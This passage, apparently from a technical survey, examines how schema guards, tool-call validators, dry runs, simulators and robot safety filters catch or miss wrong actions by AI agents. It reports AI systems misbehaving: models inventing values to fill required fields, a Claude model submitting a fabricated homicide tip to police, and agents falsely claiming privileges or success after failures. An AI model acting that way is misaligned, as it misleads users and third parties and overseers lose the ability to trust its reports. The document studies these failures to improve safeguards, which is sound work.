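Even a perfect score on this benchmark would only show that the record matches its source. Suppose a supplier's invoice is for €4,000 and the agent copies the amount and the account number correctly. If the developer already paid that invoice last week, or is disputing it, she would not want the transfer even though every value in it is correct.

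### Required fields and invented values

Marking a field as required catches omissions, but it can also cause errors, because a model that lacks the information may fill it in anyway. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this with questions that have no answer. In the main experiment, thirteen models read a social media post with its like and reply counts but not the text of any reply, and then had to describe how people had reacted. Usman varied only the format of the answer.

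| Model | Invented a reaction in prose | In JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | In JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine smaller open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest result. When it answered in prose, it almost always stated that it had no replies to go on, but when it was given required fields, it reported a public mood in all 40 trials. Haiku 4.5 never filled in the required fields and instead explained in prose every time why it could not answer.

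Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to invent reactions. That is convincing for GPT-5.5 but much less so for Sonnet and most of the small models, which invented reactions nearly as often in prose. The schema also gave GPT-5.5 no way to mark an answer as a guess, so a program reading the field would treat a guess as a finding. This is a problem even if, as one could argue in GPT-5.5's defense, a required field amounts to a request for a best guess.

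A second test suggests that fields with a fixed list of options are the most dangerous. The models filled in a form about each customer, using support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. When GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, it invented one in all 20 trials. When it had to quote the customer in a free-text field, it wrote that no quote was available. With a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the required fields did no harm when the information existed.

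The `recipient` field in the transfer schema is more like the fixed list than the free text. If the developer writes "refund Ana for the broken lamp" and the agent cannot find Ana's account, the pattern does not allow "unknown", so the agent can only break the format or produce four digits. Usman did not test payments, and a model may be more careful with money than with a stranger's opinions. Sonnet, for example, invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials but never the words of a customer. A developer would need to test the model on the actual form before relying on such differences.

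Prompting is a weak remedy. Usman added an instruction not to infer the mood, but when the fields were required, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested, although there were only ten trials per model. A better remedy is to let the schema accept a second kind of answer, such as a "needs information" status with the name of the missing field. Opus 4.8 did something like this unprompted on the support tickets, returning a small JSON object of its own design that gave its status as insufficient data, with a reason.

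Such an option works only if the model uses it. GPT-5.5 always did in the first experiment, but most of the small models hardly ever did. Usman then tested five small models with constrained decoding that allowed the value "insufficient evidence". None of them chose it for the overall mood in 200 trials. Two of them used it 12 times in a less important field, so they were able to select it. A team that adds the option should count how often its own model selects it when information is missing, and make sure the answer reaches a person who can supply the missing value.

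### Retrying until the format is right

When an output fails a schema check, many systems return the error to the model and ask it to try again. This is sensible for a missing bracket, but risky when the failure was the only sign that the agent lacked information or had misunderstood the task.

An ordinary parser would treat each of Haiku's explained refusals as malformed JSON, and a retry loop would discard it and ask for the fields again. Usman did not test retries, but the figures for Opus 4.8 allow a rough estimate. Opus invented an answer in 13% of its trials with required fields. If each attempt is independent and the loop rejects everything else, the chance of ending with an invented answer is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about half, after five attempts, and about three quarters after ten. Real attempts are not independent, and an error message about a missing field may lead the model to invent a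 value sooner. When the loop accepts an invented answer, the developer sees a valid call and no record of the earlier refusals.

Checking and retrying can also improve results. In *Try, Check and Retry*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) divided a long list of tools into small groups and had a model attempt a call with each group. A rule-based check discarded any call with an unknown tool, a wrong or missing argument name, or a value of the wrong type. The model then chose again from the tools whose calls had passed. With 20 tools to choose from, a small Qwen model's average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 29.5% to 54.6%. Part of that gain comes from the shorter list, since retrieving the most relevant tools without any check raised accuracy to 45.3%.

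The model still got nearly half of the tasks wrong, and an accuracy score does not separate mistakes that trigger an error from those that look fine. There is little direct evidence on how often retries turn the first kind into the second. A team can collect its own by saving the first attempt as well as the last. If the first attempt had no recipient and the third has one, someone should find out where the account number came from before the money is sent. It is also safer to retry only for syntax errors and to ask the user for missing values.

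### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the case as an example of a model wrongly submitting a sensitive form on a real website. According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" in an automated test. One of those pages described the murder and had a form for tips.

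Claude wrote that it might have information about the case and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description of a suspect. A web form can check that a box contains text or that an email address is correctly formatted, but not whether the writer was ever in the area.

The test's written rules had the same kind of gap. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The rules did not cover submitting forms in general, so a guard that enforced them literally could have let the tip through, even though nobody at Anthropic wanted a false witness statement sent to the police.

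According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic notified the police in October, and they then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) notes that the company did not say how many incidents it had found or how many transcripts it had reviewed, so the case does not show how common such submissions are.

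Nothing in these accounts suggests that a required field forced Claude to invent the sighting. The instruction to come up with a task and perform it may have been enough. The same model, Haiku 4.5, refused all 40 of Usman's required forms rather than describe replies it had not seen, so a team that had tested it only on those forms would have had no warning of the tip.

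## Tool-call validators: the call can run, but is it the right call?

A tool-call validator catches more mistakes than a schema guard because it can read the state of the system that the call would change. Suppose a customer has ordered the same lamp twice, and the developer asks her agent to cancel order 1024, the duplicate. The agent swaps two digits and sends `cancel_order(order_id=1042)`. Order 1042 is another customer's dining table, which is due to leave the warehouse tomorrow.

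```
cancel_order(order_id: integer)
  requires:  the order exists; its status is "paid"
  effects:   its status becomes "cancelled"; the shop refunds the customer
```

The validator first checks that `cancel_order` is in the list of available tools, which catches a call to a tool the agent has invented. It then compares the arguments with the tool's schema, which catches a missing order number or one written out in words. Next, it queries the shop's database, which catches a nonexistent order such as 10424 when the shop has only reached order 5,000. Finally, it reads the order's status, which catches an attempt to cancel something that has already shipped. The agent's call passes all four checks because the tool exists, 1042 is an integer, and the order is in the database with the status "paid". The call is still wrong because the customer who placed the order didn't ask to cancel it.

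*Contract2Tool* (2026) traces the idea of describing an action by its preconditions and effects to STRIPS, an early planning system. Few tools come with such a description, or contract, so the paper studies whether software can learn one from evidence about the tool. A thousand past cancellations might show that an order's status must be "paid" before it can be cancelled, but not which order the developer means today.

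*ToolGate* (2026) adds a check after the call. Its algorithm skips any tool whose precondition does not hold, runs the call, and then tests a postcondition, which states what the call should have achieved. In this example, the postcondition would be "order 1042 is cancelled", which is true. If the postcondition fails, the algorithm tries another tool without updating its record of the state. This is harmless for a search but risky for a refund, because the first attempt may have gone through.

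### Reading the live system

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, measured how much a validator gains by looking at the real system. They studied agents that fix bugs in Python projects, where an agent may try to run a script that does not exist or import a function that a module lacks. StateMirror works out the set of assumptions φ(a) behind a proposed action a. It then tests each assumption p against the state s of the workspace with a read-only probe ψ(p, s), and objects to the action if this set is not empty:

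H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false}

On 2,508 actions that people had labeled, 94.0% of StateMirror's flags were correct, and it caught 72.2% of the calls that could not run as intended. A linter, which looks for errors in code without consulting the workspace, caught 2.5%. Three language models that received a summary of the workspace caught between 44.5% and 54.2%, and typically took about 15 seconds or more per action, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror. Looking up the state of the workspace therefore works better than a model's guess for checking feasibility, but H depends only on a and s, so the same-inputs argument applies to it.

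### Fewer invalid calls, no more solved tasks

Shan and colleagues also tried blocking impossible calls before they ran. On 79 tasks in which StateMirror had found such a call, they let the agent continue both with and without the block. Blocking cut the agent's running time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%, but the agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way. This is not surprising, because a missing file produces an error anyway and agents often recover from it. The impossible calls probably weren't what stopped the agent from solving the other 31.

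When a validator blocks a call, the agent has to send a different one, which may be feasible without being right. Shan and colleagues counted a call as repaired when the reported mismatch was gone and, in their live tests, the new call ran. By that standard, an agent that tries to cancel order 10424, learns that it doesn't exist, and then cancels order 1042 has repaired its call, whether or not the user wanted order 1042 cancelled.

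In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) separate three kinds of failure. Interface misuse is a call that breaks the declared format. An execution failure is a well-formed call that cannot run, for example because a file is missing. Semantic misuse is a well-formed call that does nothing for the task, such as an irrelevant search. In a small pilot, they gave an agent the same information about its tools either in prose or as a JSON Schema. The average counts were as follows.

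| Failure | Prose | JSON Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Interface misuse | 5.39 | 3.72 |
| Execution failure | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Semantic misuse | 0.93 | 3.03 |

Adding detailed error messages to the schema changed none of these averages. The schema reduced interface misuse, as intended, and execution failures, already rare, disappeared. But semantic misuse more than tripled, and the columns add up to nearly the same total, 6.86 and 6.75. The model may have made about as many bad calls as before, with more of them well-formed.

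The evidence for this is weak. Sigdel and Baral tested a single model on eight tasks, and it solved none of them in any condition. The model had half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A capable model might use the schema to make better calls, and this pilot could not have detected that.

### When the wrong target exists

Looking up objects works well in a code project because most wrong file names do not exist. But if the shop numbers its orders from 1 to 5,000, swapping the last two digits of an order number almost always gives another real order, so the lookup misses the error.

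A check digit would catch this slip. One scheme multiplies the four digits by 1, 2, 3 and 4, adds the results, and takes the remainder after dividing by 11. For 1024 the sum is 1 + 0 + 6 + 16 = 23 and the remainder is 1, so the full order number becomes 1024-1. For 1042 the sum is 21 and the remainder is 10, so if the agent swaps the digits and sends 1042-1, the validator rejects it. But the check digit does not help when an agent picks the wrong order from a list, because the agent then copies a complete, valid number.

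Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested five models for this kind of mistake on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when the company has more than one Alex. They organized the agent in six ways, and no run chose the wrong tool. But with the four methods that required the agent to act, 24% to 26% of runs acted on the wrong person, document or event.

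That rate is weak evidence of how often such errors occur in everyday use, because most of the tasks contained a deliberate source of confusion, and any action counted as wrong if the request did not identify a single target. The errors were also concentrated in a few kinds of task. Nearly every run went wrong when the target depended on timing, but none did when the agent had to tell near-duplicate records apart.

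The other two methods let the agent hold back unless one candidate clearly stood out. They eliminated wrong-target actions, but completed only 26% to 32% of the tasks, compared with about 74% for the rest. Only about 8% of the runs involved a request with no recoverable answer, so the agent mostly held back on tasks it could in principle have finished. A shop might accept that tradeoff for refunds, but probably not for looking up an address.

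Agents do not reliably correct a wrong target after the call has run. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, replaced one argument in an agent's first call with a wrong but valid value, for example by changing a weather query for London to one for Manchester. The agent received the reply for Manchester and could have queried again. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the final answer was wrong in 52.4% of runs without the change and 74.5% of runs with it.

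The increase was 44.7 percentage points in the pairs where the changed run produced no tool errors. The overall figure is lower partly because some models rarely got a call to run. These were older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in a setup that itself caused many errors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents. If a call is wrong, an agent can repeat a weather query, but the owner of order 1042 may already have received a refund and a confusing email.

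### What a dry run reads

In a dry run, the server processes a request without carrying it out. This can catch violations of rules that the validator's author forgot or never knew about. But the term "dry run" covers quite different checks.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a dry run for its EC2 virtual servers that checks only whether the caller has the required permissions. It reports success as an error called `DryRunOperation`, so an agent that treats every error as a failure will misread it. AWS describes a dry run for its key-management service that also checks the parameters. Kubernetes (2019), a system for running software across many servers, has a fuller dry run. The server fills in default values, validates the object, applies its admission rules and returns the finished object without storing it.

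The call that cancels order 1042 would pass all three kinds of validator. But the fullest kind, the dry run, could also return something like "dining table, €900, full refund to B. Okafor", and the developer would see at once that this is not a lamp. Software that keeps only the pass discards this information, so for actions that are hard to undo, it is better to show the person what the dry run returned. The result also holds only for the moment of the test, since the warehouse may ship the order a minute later.

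### Simulating the call, then reading the request

Many tools have no dry run, but a simulator can stand in for one. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that imitates a tool from its written specification. Fixed rules check the tool's name and the format of its arguments. A helper language model then looks for values that have the right type but make no sense, such as "Apple Inc." in a field for a stock ticker, where AAPL belongs. If the call passes, one model prompt generates a plausible reply and another updates a record of the resulting state. A judge model compares that record with the user's task. If something is missing, the agent tries again in the simulation before it uses a real tool.

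On a set of single calls, the rules caught 100% of the syntactic errors. As the helper, GPT-4o caught 71% of the semantic errors, GPT-4.1-nano caught 69% and the small Qwen-2.5-7B caught 63%. None of the three rejected a correct call.

The helper probably would not catch order 1042. Zhang and colleagues write that it reads the user's task, but their appendix lists the call and the tool's schema as its main inputs. With only those inputs, it could not know about order 1024. Its prompt also tells it to accept a value when uncertain.

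The judge of task completion does read the task. It recognized 87.5% of failed attempts and, with simulated tools, accepted 91.3% of successful ones. Without Gecko, GPT-4o solved 61% of the tasks in this benchmark. If 61% of attempts are successful, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an accepted attempt is successful:

(0.61 × 0.913) / (0.61 × 0.913 + 0.39 × 0.125) ≈ 0.92

A pass from this judge is substantial evidence that an attempt is right, although about 1 in 12 accepted attempts would still be wrong. Retries weaken that evidence, as they do with other checks.

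Zhang and colleagues also tested Gecko with parts removed. The full system raised GPT-4o's score from 61.0% to 72.0%. GPT-4o still scored 70.5% without the argument checks, but only 61.5% without the judge, which compares the result with what the user asked for. Nearly all of the improvement therefore depended on the judge. This test covered only one model on one benchmark, though Gecko also raised the newer GPT-5.5's overall score on a broader set of tasks from 75.6% to 81.1%.

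Even a perfect judge of this kind compares the result only with the request as written. If the developer typed 1042 herself when she meant 1024, the judge should accept the cancellation of 1042.

A simulated pass can also be weaker evidence than a real lookup. Gecko prompts the model that simulates replies to invent realistic data when a requested item is missing, and to report success for changes that do not contradict earlier replies. A simulated cancellation of order 10424 would probably succeed, even though the order does not exist. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem on one benchmark by using real read-only tools and simulating only the tools that change something. The shop should do the same, since looking up an order is harmless.

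### Claims in the text around a call

A validator normally checks the call and ignores the text the model writes around it. *HALLPERM*, by Alam, Ahad and colleagues, examined both. The researchers gave 16 models six tools, five of which had risky parameters that the documentation left out, such as `sandbox=false`, which would run code outside its protected environment. The models used such parameters in only six of 768 trials (0.78%), but the researchers found "semantic risk" in 65.95% of trials. They concluded that models often appear compliant while expressing unsafe intent.

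The second figure counts trials in which the model's prose claims or implies a special privilege, not trials in which the model does harm. A filter searched for phrases such as "outside the sandbox" and "admin access", and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses that matched. The prompts made such phrases likely. One was "Execute this code outside the sandbox so it can access the filesystem". In half of the trials, the model also had instructions to try its best with the tool even if the task needed an undocumented capability.

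In one of the paper's examples, the model sends an ordinary piece of code and writes that it will run outside the sandbox. A real server would have run it inside. The study used no real servers and ran each configuration only once.

The false claims still matter to anyone who approves an agent's actions. An agent could also write "cancelling the duplicate lamp" above a call that cancels a dining table. The person approving the call should see the call itself and the order details, not only the agent's description.

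### A correct call can change on its way

A validator's verdict is also of little use if the program executes a different call from the one the validator checked. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this fault in shell calls, the text commands that coding agents send to an operating system. Such a command passes through several programs before it reaches its target, and each may interpret the text again. The paper defines intent-execution correspondence as a match between the action that runs and the call the agent sent, so "intent" here means the agent's call, not what the user wanted.

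Researchers replayed 47,828 calls from real work on Windows without executing them. The Bash tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 902 (12.0%) of the 7,491 calls that carried embedded code, escape sequences or long text. It did not change Bash calls without these features. The most common fault was that pairs of backslashes became single ones. In 80.7% of those cases, the altered command ran with no reported error. On Linux, there were no changes in 4,012 calls from nine developers using Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The fault therefore lay in how the software started the shell on Windows, not in the language model.

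Calls through PowerShell, a Windows shell, could lose their quotation marks. If a validator approves a command to delete the folder `"old orders"` and the quotation marks are then lost, the program may receive two names, `old` and `orders`, and delete the current orders. In one of the researchers' tests, 13 models each wrote a correct command to save a project change with a particular message. The right message arrived in only 1 of 39 runs, and in 19 runs the agent claimed success after a failure.

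This fault is easy to blame on the model because logs usually record the call the agent sent, not the one that arrived. In a study by Yang and colleagues, human labelers traced 56 of 102 failures to the route. A language model that read the logs attributed 97 of the 102 to the agent's model.

Their remedy, INTACT, delivers each command in a form that intermediate programs do not reinterpret, such as a file, and refuses any command it cannot deliver unchanged. In a replay of 173 failures that involved a changed call, it fixed 137. Developers should place a validator after the last program that can alter the call, or compare what arrives with what the validator approved. Neither measure helps with order 1042, which would reach the database exactly as the agent sent it.

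### Which step catches which failure

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose tools change over time, distinguishes between syntax errors, wrong tool choices, and wrong values in a well-formed call, such as swapped identities. The table applies similar distinctions to the shop's orders. The validator stops at the first failure, and the dry run applies all of the server's rules.

| Failure | Tool exists | Arguments match | Order exists | Preconditions hold | Dry run succeeds |
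|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invents a tool, `void_order` | Fail | | | | |
| The order number is missing | Pass | Fail | | | |
| The agent adds an undocumented parameter | Pass | Fail | | | |
| The agent sends 10424, which does not exist | Pass | Pass | Fail | | |
| The order has already shipped | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | |
| The account has no right to issue refunds | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
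| The agent cancels an order when asked to change its address | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The agent sends 1042 when asked to cancel 1024 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The developer types 1042 but means 1024 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The agent's call is correct but changes after the checks | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

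## Robot safety filters: a safe motion toward the wrong goal

The guards on tool calls reject a bad call, but a robot safety filter usually corrects a bad command and lets the robot continue. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital robot to take a box of medicine to bed 4. The robot's planner, the software that chooses its movements, mistakenly sends it to bed 6. The filter slows the robot near walls and steers it around people, and the medicine arrives undamaged at the wrong bed.

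### How the standard filter works

A designer starts by writing safety as a function h(x) of the robot's state x, which might include its position and speed. The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives a compact version of the standard filter, for a robot whose state changes at the rate

ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u

Here u is the command, f(x) is the change that would happen without one, and B(x) describes the command's effect. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate ḣ = ∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + B(x)u), where ∇h(x) lists how strongly h depends on each part of the state. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

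ḣ ≥ −α(h(x))

The function α is continuous and strictly increasing, and α(0) = 0. The margin may therefore fall quickly while it is large, but it must fall more slowly as it shrinks, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. If every state has an available command that meets this condition, h is a control barrier function.

The planner proposes a command u_nom, and the filter solves a small optimization problem:

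u* = the u that minimizes ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h(x))

If the planner's command meets the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the robot carries out the nearest command that does. The simplest choice of α multiplies h by a constant rate, also written α. Then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h stays above zero if the robot starts with a positive margin.

Suppose the hospital robot is 0.5 m from a wall and must stay at least 0.2 m away. If d is its distance from the wall, then h = d − 0.2 = 0.3. The command u is the robot's speed toward the wall, so ḣ = −u. With a rate of 1 per second, the condition becomes −u ≥ −0.3, which caps the approach speed at 0.3 m/s. The table shows what happens as the robot gets closer while the planner's requested speed stays at 0.25 m/s.

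| Distance from wall | h | Speed cap | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.3 | 0.3 m/s | 0.25 m/s (unchanged) |
| 0.4 m | 0.2 | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The guarantee assumes that the model of the robot and the measured distance are both right. If the sensor reads 10 cm too far, the robot can come within 0.1 m of the wall.

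The calculation uses the distance, the required margin, the rate and the planner's command. At half a meter, the speed cap is 0.3 m/s whether the box contains the right patient's medicine or another patient's. The same-inputs argument also applies here, since the filter's output depends only on x and u_nom.

### Staying close to the planner's command

The filter minimizes any departure from the planner's command. This makes sense if the planner is heading for the right place, but if it isn't, the filter preserves as much of the mistake as safety allows.

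Suppose a trolley blocks the middle of the ward, with bed 6 beyond it to the left and bed 4 beyond it to the right. The nurse asked for bed 4, but the planner is aiming for bed 6, so its command points slightly left of the trolley's center. The filter has to turn the robot left or right to avoid the trolley, and it turns left because that is the smaller change to the command. Turning right would be just as safe and would take the robot toward bed 4.

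A filter can stop a wrong delivery by luck, for example if bed 6 is inside a zone that the robot must not enter. PostgreSQL's rule about open connections also protected the shop's live database by accident. If the routes to both beds are equally clear, passing the filter is no evidence that the robot is going to the right bed.

### Safe without getting anything done

Control engineers distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) explains that a safety property rules out bad events, while a liveness property guarantees that a good event will eventually happen. Never leaving the safe set is a safety property, and eventually reaching a target is a liveness, or goal, property.

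A robot that never moves can satisfy the first without the second. In the wall example, a speed of zero meets the filter's condition at every safe distance, so the robot can stay in the pharmacy all day with a perfect safety record and the medicine undelivered. (Standing still is not always safe, since a drone would fall and a parked robot might block a fire exit.)

The filter can also stop a robot short of a target that its planner would otherwise have reached. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that adding a filter may create new resting points away from the target, and that some are stable, meaning that the robot returns to them after a small push. Suppose bed 4 is on the far side of a long wall and a simple planner steers straight at it. Once the robot reaches its minimum distance from the wall, the filter removes the part of the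 command that points into the wall and leaves the part that runs along it. The robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the bed, where it stops, and it slides back there if someone pushes it sideways.

A planner with a map would use the door, but obstacles missing from the map can cause the same trouble. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also studies filtered systems that repeat a loop forever or follow paths that grow without bound. Whoever approves a robot should therefore ask for its task completion rate as well as its collision rate.

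Even a proof that the robot reaches its target covers only the target in the planner, which here is bed 6. As with a formally valid plan, a person or system had to specify that target.

### Plans that a robot can execute but nobody wants

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022), a study relevant to household robots, measured this difference for whole plans. The researchers asked language models to plan 88 tasks, such as making breakfast, and scored each plan for executability and correctness. A plan was executable if a household simulator could parse it and no step broke a common-sense rule, for example by taking milk from a closed fridge. Ten people judged correctness by whether the steps would complete the task. The researchers point out that a program for wandering around the house is highly executable but mostly not correct.

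The models' free-form plans were often sensible, but the simulator could rarely run them. So the researchers replaced each step with the most similar of 47,522 steps the simulator allowed, and showed the model the replacement before it wrote the next step. They also gave the model an example plan from a similar task.

| Source of the plans | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, free-form | 7.8% | 77.9% |
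| GPT-3, corrected | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Codex, free-form | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| Codex, corrected | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| People, using the simulator's own steps | 100% | 70.1% |

The correction made far more plans executable, but the share that people judged correct fell by 10 to 12 percentage points. The correctness scores have standard errors of 5 to 8 points, so the true drop could be much smaller. Still, nothing in these results suggests that making plans executable made them more correct.

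The researchers found two main causes of the drop. A compound step such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste had no single equivalent in the simulator, so the nearest allowed step lost part of the meaning. Other plans ended early because no allowed step was similar enough. Constrained decoding can cause the first kind of error in a payment call by replacing an unsupported currency with a supported one.

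Executability by itself can be misleading. GPT-2 is older and smaller than GPT-3, but its larger version wrote executable plans 39.4% of the time, five times as often as GPT-3 did without correction. People judged only 29.3% of its plans correct. Most of the small models' executable plans ignored the task and repeated the example in the prompt, which was a plan for a different task.

### SayCan: usefulness times feasibility

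Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, combined the two considerations in a system called SayCan. Their robot had a library of short skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up an apple. For each skill, a language model estimated the probability that it was a useful next step for the instruction. A separate model, trained on the robot's successes and failures, estimated the probability that the skill would succeed in the current state. SayCan multiplied the two numbers, carried out the skill with the highest product, and repeated this until the best next step was to stop.

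The team tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. People judged 84% of its plans correct, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. Without the feasibility estimate, 67% of the plans were correct. Another version, which let the language model write freely and then matched each step to the nearest skill, produced correct plans 74% of the time. For instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the kitchen, removing the estimate reduced correct plans from 64% to 18%.

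Removing the language model reduced performance much more. When the team fed the whole instruction directly to the robot's motion controller, the robot completed none of the tasks. When they matched the instruction to the most similar known command, it completed 9%. These figures are not exactly comparable with the 67%, because they measure completed tasks rather than correct plans. These versions also could not break a long instruction into steps. Still, the robot had the same kinds of physical skills in every version, and it could do little with them unless something worked out what the instruction required.

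Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success can also favor an easier skill over one the person wants more. Suppose someone asks for water, and the language model gives "pick up the water" a usefulness of 0.6 and "pick up the cola" 0.3. If the water is behind other bottles, picking it up might have a 0.2 chance of success, compared with 0.9 for the cola. The products are 0.12 and 0.27, so the robot brings cola. A designer can reduce this risk by using feasibility only to rule skills out, and by having the robot report when it rules out the most useful one.

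In *CAPE*, Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022) tested both approaches in the same household simulator. They gave their version of SayCan a perfect feasibility check, so every step it chose could run. CAPE prompts the language model for a plan, and when a step's preconditions fail, it gives the model the reason and prompts it for a corrective step.

| Method | Executable plans | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
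| Huang and colleagues' correction | 72.5% | 38.2% |
| SayCan with perfect feasibility | 100% | 28.9% |
| CAPE, best version | 96.3% | 49.6% |

Every SayCan plan in this test was executable, but only 28.9% were correct, so knowing that a plan could run did not help identify the correct ones. In their robot trials, Raman and colleagues observed that the feasibility check narrowed the choice too much. When the useful action was temporarily impossible, SayCan tended to choose some other possible action instead of the one that would remove the obstacle. The test may have put SayCan at a disadvantage, since the simulator had over 50,000 combinations of action and object, and the researchers scored at most 1,500 of them at each step. The raters also saw each plan only up to the first step that could not run, so failed steps somewhat lowered the other two methods' correctness scores.

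These numbers come from language models that are several years old, and current models would probably write much better plans. Many newer robots use a single network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Such a network need not produce the two separate estimates that SayCan's developers could read for every skill. This makes a separate filter more attractive, and several groups have tried to build filters that cover more than collisions.

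### A filter that recognizes spills and fire hazards

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a robot arm safety filter that accounts for what the objects are. An ordinary filter allows the arm to carry a cup of water over a laptop because there is no collision. Their system builds a map of the scene from camera images and labels the objects. It then uses a language model, GPT-4o, to determine which positions are unsafe for the held object, whether the arm should be more cautious near each item, and whether it may rotate what it is holding.

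The answers become part of the same optimization problem. "Above the laptop" becomes a region with its own barrier function, and "be cautious" becomes a smaller α, so the arm approaches that region more slowly. The rule against rotation adds a penalty for tilting but doesn't forbid it.

People then steered the arm by remote control through 40 movements with each version of the filter. The table gives the average share of time steps with at least one broken constraint, for some of the combinations.

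| Scene and held object | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Books, cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The geometric filter was enough for the sponge but missed most of the problems with the water and the candle. In a real kitchen, the semantic filter also stopped a learned controller from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurized spray can on a stove.

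The zeros count violations of constraints that the system itself generated, so they do not show that the constraints were right. Brunke and colleagues tested that separately on more than 50 constraints that people had written. The language model found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it produced were correct. The other 40% would make the arm avoid harmless movements. The researchers had adjusted their prompt until it did well on this test, so accuracy in an unfamiliar home may be lower.

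The filter takes as input the labels of the objects in the scene and in the gripper, but not the person's task. If two identical cups stand on the table and one belongs to somebody else, it treats them alike. It can also interfere with a reasonable request. When the arm holds a cup of water, the filter penalizes tilting to avoid a spill. But the robot has to tilt the cup to water a plant, and the filter's inputs do not distinguish that from spilling water on the floor.

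### Filters that take instructions

A person can state some of these conditions directly. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) built a mobile robot filter that accepts instructions such as "don't go under the standing desk". A language model turns each instruction into a JSON record with a constraint type, an object, a minimum distance and two speed limits. Cameras locate the object. The filter then simulates possible movements over a short period and changes the planner's command if that command would break a constraint.

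In simulation, the researchers ran each instruction five times. They counted a run as a success if the robot reached its destination without breaking any constraint.

| Type of instruction | Followed the instruction | Success | Success with a collision filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid going beneath an object | 100% | 92% | 52% |
| Keep a distance | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Move slowly near an object | 93% | 90% | 10% |
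| Vague warnings, such as "be extra careful near stairs" | 100% | 60% | 0% |

The last row clearly shows that a robot can stay safe without reaching its goal. The robot obeyed every vague warning but failed to arrive in 40% of the runs. Half of those failures came from a camera system that marked too large an area as forbidden, and the other half from a filter that kept overriding the planner. There were only ten such runs, so the percentages are rough.

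The language model produced a correct record in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight, so this small test found no confident mistranslations. The record's format is a bigger limitation. It has no field for noise, so the system has to express one of the researchers' examples, "be quiet around the bed", as a distance and a speed. A robot that beeped while passing slowly at that distance would satisfy both.

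Feng and colleagues' filter partly checks intent, because it uses evidence of what a person wants. But it uses that evidence only to set safety conditions, not to check the errand. If the nurse adds "go slowly near the patients", the robot will slow down but still go to bed 6, even if she meant another bed.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single network to do this without an intermediate written record. The network takes camera images, the robot's joint readings, a constraint stated in words and a proposed action, and estimates whether the action will lead to a violation. If the action's safety score is too low, the filter looks for a nearby action with a higher score.

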